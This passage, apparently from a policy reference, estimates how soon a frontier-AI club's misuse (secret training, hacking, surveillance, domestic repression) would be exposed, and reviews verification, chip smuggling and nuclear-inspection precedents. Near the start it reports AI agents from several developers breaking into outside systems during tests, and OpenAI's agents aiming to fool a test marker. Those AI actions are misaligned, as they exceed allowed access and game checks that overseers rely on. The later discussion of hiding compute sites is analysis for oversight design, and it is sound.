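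| Claude in the Venezuela raid | 3 January 2026 | not known | not known | 13 February 2026 | about 6 weeks |
| Anthropic's test break-ins | from April 2026 | not known | by 30 July 2026 | 30 July 2026 | 3 to 4 months |
| Google's test break-ins | May 2026 | not known | by September 2026 | September 2026 | about 4 months |
| Medicare portal | 19 June 2026 | OpenAI | by 12 August 2026 | 24 September 2026 | 97 days |
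| Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July 2026 | Hugging Face | 20 July 2026 | 16 July 2026; OpenAI's role on 21 July | 5 days; 10 days |

These lags are much shorter than the median of seven years for the older surveillance and hacking cases, but the comparison is unfair. The older lags are measured from the start of a programme, which may run for years, while these are mostly measured from a single event. Truncation also affects these cases most, because any incident that will take seven years to come out is still secret.

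A more serious difficulty is that four of the six cases were accidents. Nobody at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google is known to have wanted the break-ins, so admitting them was somewhat embarrassing but did not reveal a plan. The companies also had strong reasons to admit them. Hugging Face had already gone public, and its logs contained the name of an OpenAI server. Customers and regulators would have judged a cover-up much more harshly than a mistake. Even so, OpenAI took at least four weeks to tell Australia.

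A government that had ordered the same intrusions could have classified the logs, and would have had no reason to search months of records for victims to notify. It would also have chosen methods that avoided detection. OpenAI's agents focused on fooling a test marker rather than Services Australia, but the agency's staff still missed the intrusion.

The accidents are better evidence of how well victims detect attacks. Hugging Face used its own AI tools to catch a large attack by very capable AI within days, and told the public about it without needing the developer's help. It needed help, or at least more time, to learn who was responsible. Organisations with good monitoring will probably notice an AI attack on that scale whoever orders it, but they may not be able to identify the attacker if the only other logs belong to a state that won't compare them with the victim's.

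## Would misuse by a frontier AI club become known, how soon, and through whom?

Sustained misuse by a frontier AI club would probably come out in the end, but quite possibly after the damage was done. This reference's own estimate is that a single secret programme would have between a one-in-six and a one-in-three chance of exposure within five years, depending on the kind of misuse:

- secret training, in which a member builds a more capable model than the club's rules allow;
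- hacking of outsiders, using AI that the victims are not allowed to have;
- surveillance of outsiders, using AI to search and read their communications;
- use against domestic opponents, such as politicians, journalists or protesters.

The table gives this reference's judgement of how much each channel could reveal.

| Channel | Secret training | Hacking of outsiders | Surveillance of outsiders | Domestic opponents |
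|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders | strong | moderate | strong | strong |
| Victims and security companies | none | strong | weak | moderate |
| Rival or excluded states | strong | moderate | weak | weak |
| Overseers | moderate | weak | moderate | moderate |
| Suppliers | moderate | weak | moderate | moderate |
| Journalists without a leak | moderate | weak | weak | moderate |

### Secret training beyond agreed limits

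Training a frontier model takes chips, electricity, a large building and hundreds of people, so it is harder to hide than a wiretap. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the RAND Corporation, describe six ways for states to check one another's large-scale AI work:

- security features inside the chips, which record what the chips have done;
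- network taps, which copy the data passing between chips;
- sensors that measure, for example, a data centre's power use, so that inspectors can compare it with the work its owner has declared;
- whistleblower programmes;
- interviews with staff;
- spying by national intelligence services.

Baker and colleagues call these methods layers, because a violator would have to get past all of them. The three technical layers are not ready, and a determined state could probably get round them today. States could start using the other three soon, but their reliability is unclear, because a violator could limit the work to a few people it had vetted and was watching.

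Developing recent models with only a few people would have been difficult. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. They expect development to need fewer people as AI takes over the engineering, although somebody would still have to build and maintain the data centres.

States outside the club would have no right to install sensors or interview staff, so they would have to rely on satellites, spies and public records. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, studied how large a site must be for such methods to detect it. They measured size in H100-equivalents, each the computing power of one H100, a widely used Nvidia chip.

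Satellites can usually pick out a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draws about 10 megawatts, because the cooling towers or large chillers it needs look out of place on such a small building. A site with 1,000 has cooling equipment that looks like a hospital's or a hotel's, and a site with 100 fits in a 12-metre container.

Those figures assume that nobody is hiding the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders could not rule out a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if a state were trying to hide it. A site at the top of that range would need about 130 megawatts. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) points out that some aircraft carriers have reactors about that powerful, so a state might be able to power such a site without using the public grid.

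A state could even put its data centre under the sea. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a working underwater data centre might escape detection completely. But large training runs need a lot of hands-on repair, which is extremely difficult under water, and satellites could watch the few shipyards and cable-laying ships able to build such a site.

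In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published Plan A, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to open their data centres to each other. The group estimates that China could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power (an 80 per cent range) without the United States getting unambiguous evidence of a violation. This assumes that China begins diverting chips a year before the deal and that both sides act competently. The group says that its members had different intuitions about secret projects and that it remains very uncertain.

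Even a small percentage could be a lot of hardware. In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, and 1.4 per cent of that is 2.8 million.

One reason for confidence, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview about Plan A, is that about 99 per cent of AI computing power is in large data centres that states could declare. But outsiders would still have to find any site that a state left out. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, had used public sources to locate only 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, though it had looked only for large sites and could name the companies that owned 78 per cent of the chips.

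A member could also break the rules by improving its methods instead of building a bigger model. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a finding that developers needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents to come up with about half the innovations used in two leading models. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all the world's clusters of that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a cheat would eventually need a larger, more visible site to test them.

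Scher lists 28 ways to verify limits on AI research and judges that whistleblowers and intelligence services would be best at finding secret projects. Unknown data centres are the hardest problem, and it will get worse if AI learns to do the research itself, because a secret project would then need only chips, whereas now it also needs experts.

### Evidence from chip smuggling and nuclear inspections

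Chip smuggling gives a rough idea of how much hidden hardware outsiders notice. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) adds up the smuggling alleged in indictments and press investigations, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. It estimates that smugglers moved 660,000 in total, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Outsiders had therefore documented about 45 per cent of the smuggled chips on the central estimate, and between a fifth and nearly all of them across the range.

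Epoch had to assume, rather than measure, the share of smuggling that gets noticed. It chose a central figure of 25 per cent, based partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. Its separate estimate, from the number of Chinese dealers and the amount each sold, came to about 700,000, which gives the total some support.

Almost nine-tenths of the documented amount comes from two cases: an indictment of employees of the server maker Supermicro, and press reports about Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Without them, outsiders would have known of only about 30,000 H100-equivalents. The Supermicro case became public within about a year of the alleged shipments to China, but American prosecutors were enforcing American law. They would have much less reason to publicise chips their own government was hiding.

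Nuclear inspections are the closest precedent for checking compliance with an AI agreement. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews their record. The strongest systems had no known major failures and caught the few known attempts at serious cheating. An earlier system run by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, repeatedly missed undeclared sites. Iraq came close to building a bomb despite inspections. In every case the agency missed, outsiders discovered the weapons programme or the state abandoned it before it had a weapon.

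There are three reasons not to expect the same success with AI. First, the record leaves out any violations that nobody has found. Second, uranium and plutonium are rare and give off radiation, which makes them much easier to track than chips. Third, under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the IAEA's main job is to inspect countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons, while five recognised nuclear powers keep theirs. If a frontier AI club copied that arrangement, its inspectors would mostly watch the states outside the club.

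The nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow are a better model, because each side inspected the other. Baker thinks AI verification could become about as manageable as verification under those treaties, but only after substantial preparation, including developing secure ways to inspect chips without revealing their owners' secrets.

Intelligence services have also done well at tracking nuclear programmes. Alex Bollfrass, a nuclear security researcher, compared Cold War estimates by American, British and German services and described the results on Good Authority, a political science website. The American and British estimates were right well over 90 per cent of the time. When services were wrong, they usually underestimated a country's progress. Since the 1960s, underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates.

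Estimates were less accurate for large, complex programmes and more accurate where inspections were strict. Other members of an AI club would therefore probably notice a big secret project, but if they misjudged it, they would be more likely to underestimate its progress than to overestimate it.

### Could outsiders detect a stronger attacker?

Hacking leaves evidence on other people's machines, so victims and security companies have the best chance of exposing it. They revealed eight of the ten hacking campaigns and tools in the historical record. A club's exclusive AI would make their work harder. An AI that wrote new code for each victim could remove many of the shared features that researchers use to connect intrusions. Attackers could also test their code against every security product on the market before using it.

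The attackers would still have to get into somebody's system. In July 2026, Hugging Face caught a large attack by OpenAI's agents within days, but Services Australia had missed a small one the month before. A spy agency would try to make its attacks look like the small one. Victims who had kept logs and files could search them again later with better AI, as researchers did with old archives when they found fast16. A stronger attacker would therefore often delay discovery rather than prevent it, unless the victim had deleted the evidence.

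Excluded states might also buy their computer security from companies inside the club, because those companies would have the best AI. These states would then depend on the attackers' own suppliers to warn them of attacks, much as Crypto AG's customers trusted a company that the CIA owned.

The club's monopoly would help with attribution, though. If an attack was clearly beyond the ability of any state outside the club, investigators could limit their suspects to the members. They might not be able to tell which member was responsible, and if somebody had stolen a copy of the model, they could not be sure that it was a member at all.

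### Surveillance of outsiders

Surveillance of foreigners would be the hardest kind to discover from outside. A member could use AI to read messages it had collected from a cable or from its own internet companies, and the people who wrote them would see nothing unusual. If the member acted on what it learned, outsiders might guess what was happening, as other governments did after President Reagan described Libya's secret messages in 1986.

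Insiders exposed eight of the 13 surveillance programmes in the record. Insiders, including staff at the companies that ran the data centres, would probably also be the main source of disclosures about a frontier AI club. Overseers could read the logs, but many of the rules they enforce protect a country's own people much more than foreigners, so an overseer might find that the club was reading a foreign minister's e-mail and conclude that this broke no law.

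In its dispute with Anthropic, the US defence department publicly reserved the right to use AI for any lawful purpose. A government that does this has accepted few limits that it could break, so its use of AI for surveillance might not count as misuse.

### Use against domestic opponents

People inside a member state have more ways to find out that their government is using AI against them than people outside it do. They can sue, complain to legislators and talk to local journalists, and they may notice if the government acts on what it has learned. In Italy, a parliamentary committee confirmed the use of Paragon's spyware on activists about four months after WhatsApp warned the targets. Trials can also force governments to disclose secrets, though in 1973 the US government dropped a prosecution to avoid revealing the NSA's watch list.

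These routes depend on independent courts, legislatures and newspapers. The historical record includes no domestic surveillance programme in a closed state, so it gives little reason to think outsiders would learn of one in a closed member of the club.

Insiders in open states have some legal protection, but recent AI laws deal mainly with dangers created by companies. California's frontier AI law, in effect since January 2026, protects employees who work on safety risks if they report a serious public danger, or a breach of the law, to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a superior. The danger must come from a "catastrophic risk", which means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. Spying on an opposition politician would almost never qualify. The definition also excludes lawful activity by the federal government.

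The European Union's whistleblower rules have covered breaches of its AI Act since August 2026. They can also protect someone who goes to the press, for instance after the authorities have failed to act. But the AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. The bill would protect AI workers nationwide who tell the authorities or Congress about breaches of federal law or serious dangers to public safety or national security. Neither the bill nor the California law protects a person who gives classified files to a newspaper.

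Scher suggests stronger incentives for whistleblowers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives them 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement could offer similar rewards, as well as asylum for a whistleblower's family. Scher also recommends that leaders order their staff to report violations, citing as a precedent the 1973 order that produced the CIA's "family jewels".

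### Would the members keep each other's secrets?

Club members would probably stay silent about misuse that benefited them all. The intelligence services of at least nine countries knew something about Crypto AG, and none exposed it. A member that received useful intelligence from a shared AI system would have the same reason to keep quiet.

Secret training is different because a member that cheated would gain an advantage over the rest. The others would have good reason to look for violations and complain, though probably in private at first. A public accusation could break up the club, reveal how the accuser knew and invite questions about the accuser's own conduct. States can be very reluctant to accuse one another formally. Scher notes that the Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand an inspection at short notice, but none has ever done so.

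An independent inspectorate would help expose misuse. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from national intelligence services. These services could likewise tip off a club's inspectors without publishing their evidence, and the inspectors could then check for themselves. Without an inspectorate, members who suspected misuse would have to either stay silent or quarrel in public.

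Excluded states would be freer to speak, but rival states were not the first to expose any of the 23 programmes in the historical record. Two Chinese hacking groups used copies of NSA tools for their own attacks and said nothing. When rivals do make accusations, as China did against the NSA in 2025, they often withhold the evidence others would need to check the claims. An excluded state that wanted to be believed would have to publish files or malware samples, and might lose a source by doing so.

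### An estimate of how soon

The estimate that follows is this reference's own. It begins with the hazard rate, the chance per year that a secret still intact will come out. If the rate is constant and half of all secrets come out within m years, the chance of exposure within t years is:

1 − 2^(−t/m)

The median lag in the historical record is seven years. Setting m to seven years gives a 9 per cent chance of exposure within one year, 39 per cent within five and 63 per cent within ten.

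The formula fits the known cases well at ten years, by which time 15 of the 23 (65 per cent) had come out, but it overestimates how many came out early. Only seven (30 per cent) came out within five years. None came out within two years, although the formula predicts about four in that time. Every one-year figure below is therefore probably too high.

Programmes that are still secret make a bigger difference. If another 15 of the newer programmes have yet to surface, only about three in eight programmes, old or new, came out within 15 years. That implies a true median time to exposure of about 22 years. The chance of exposure would then be 3 per cent within one year, 15 per cent within five and 27 per cent within ten.

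The next table gives a separate estimate for each kind of misuse. The ranges in brackets are judgements of what is plausible, not statistical margins of error.

| Misuse | Median lag in years | Within 1 year | Within 5 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking of outsiders | 8 (4 to 20) | 8% (3 to 16) | 35% (16 to 58) | 58% (29 to 82) |
| Secret training on a large scale | 10 (4 to 30) | 7% (2 to 16) | 29% (11 to 58) | 50% (21 to 82) |
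| Use against domestic opponents | 12 (5 to 30) | 6% (2 to 13) | 25% (11 to 50) | 44% (21 to 75) |
| Surveillance of outsiders | 20 (8 to 40) | 3% (2 to 8) | 16% (8 to 35) | 29% (16 to 58) |

The median estimate for hacking is eight years. It starts from the six-year figure for the ten known hacking cases and is a compromise between hidden campaigns and stronger attackers, which raise that figure, and better defences and easier attribution, which lower it.

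The record contains no cases of secret training, so its median is based on evidence about data centres, smuggling and nuclear programmes. The median applies to a member that hides a large project from the others. If all the members break the limits together, the upper end of the range is a better guide. Research on a handful of chips might never come to light.

The estimate for misuse against domestic opponents starts from four American programmes aimed at political groups: the Army's surveillance, the CIA's anti-war operation, MINARET and COINTELPRO. The median time before they came to light was seven and a half years. The estimate is longer than that because AI would let a government run such a programme with fewer people. It assumes an open state, and the upper end of the range is more realistic for a closed one.

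ECHELON, Crypto AG and PRISM are the best precedents for surveillance of outsiders. They took 22, 25 and six years to come to light, a median of 22. The estimate is slightly lower than the median because insiders can now copy files more easily, but three cases are very little evidence.

Apart from the number of secrets still hidden, the estimate depends most on how many insiders remain. The 13 surveillance programmes took a median of eight years to come to light, and insiders exposed eight of them. If each route to exposure adds its own share to the hazard rate, making insiders a tenth as likely to expose a programme would cut the total rate by 55 per cent. The median would rise to about 18 years, and the chance of exposure within five years would fall from 35 per cent to 18 per cent. The real effect could be larger, because insider leaks also prompted several of the official inquiries.

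The estimates also depend on treating misuse as known from the first credible report, but governments and courts may want proof before they act. Journalists reported the NSA's call-records programme less than five years after it began, and the documents that proved it came out seven years after that.

### Would exposure come in time?

Some misuse does most of its harm before anyone learns of it, such as when a government uses AI to find a journalist's source. Exposure can still stop the programme and protect other people, as it did in the 1970s.

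The political harm from misuse may depend on whether it comes out before the next election. With a median lag of 12 years, misuse against an opposition party would have about a one-in-five chance of coming out within four years. A government that began spying on its opponents just after taking office would probably reach the next election without being caught. If the spying helped it win, it would have several more years to weaken the courts and newspapers that might have exposed it.

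The main question about secret training is how quickly a cheat could gain an irreversible advantage. In *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, who contributed to the plan, reports the AI Futures Project's calculation that a state hiding 1.5 per cent of the world's computing power would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, because it would have far less computing power than the projects both countries could see. By this reference's estimate, the chance of exposure within ten years is about even, but the AI Futures Project thinks a project of the size in its scenario would very probably come to light.

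The decade depends on the project staying small. If the whole club broke the limits together, it could use its main data centres instead of a hidden site. Alexander also forecasts that, without any agreement, the world could go from basically normal to being under the control of superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) in a year or two. This forecast is disputed, but if it is right and a club secretly let AI develop at that speed, the chance of exposure within two years would be only about 13 per cent at the central estimate.

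### The optimistic and pessimistic cases

An optimist would expect the members to distrust each other. If the United States and China both belonged, each would use inspectors and a large intelligence service to look for cheating by the other, as Washington and Moscow did under their most successful nuclear treaties. Checking compliance need not cost much, since Rodriguez and Cox report that the equipment might add 0.1 to 1 per cent to the price of a new data centre. The logs would show what a member had asked its AI to do and to whom, which is better evidence than most earlier leaks provided.

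A club would run a greater risk of exposure if it misused its power in several ways. If it committed all four kinds of misuse and the risks were independent, the central estimates would give a 71 per cent chance that at least one came out within five years. The risks would not be fully independent, because the same agencies might run all of them under the same secrecy. Exposing one programme would also not necessarily reveal the others. President Bush admitted to the warrantless eavesdropping in 2005, but his administration kept quiet about the call records.

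A pessimist would expect the club's members to be close allies who shared the benefits of misuse. They could carry it out in their declared data centres, have their own lawyers approve it and classify the logs, while their inspectors looked for secret projects in excluded states. AI would do work that once needed thousands of staff, so few people would have anything to leak, and those few could be the ones with the most to lose from exposure. An excluded state that noticed signs of misuse would have weaker AI to investigate with and might not be believed. If so, past programmes would be a poor guide, because nearly all of them needed many more people.

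Secret training by one member is more likely to become known, because it threatens the other members and needs equipment they can look for. Surveillance of outsiders is more likely to stay hidden, because all the members could share the results and the targets would see nothing. Hacking falls between the two, since the members might all stay silent but the victims might discover it themselves. If a government uses AI against domestic opponents, exposure depends less on the club's membership than on whether the country still has courts, legislators and journalists who can act on what an insider tells them.
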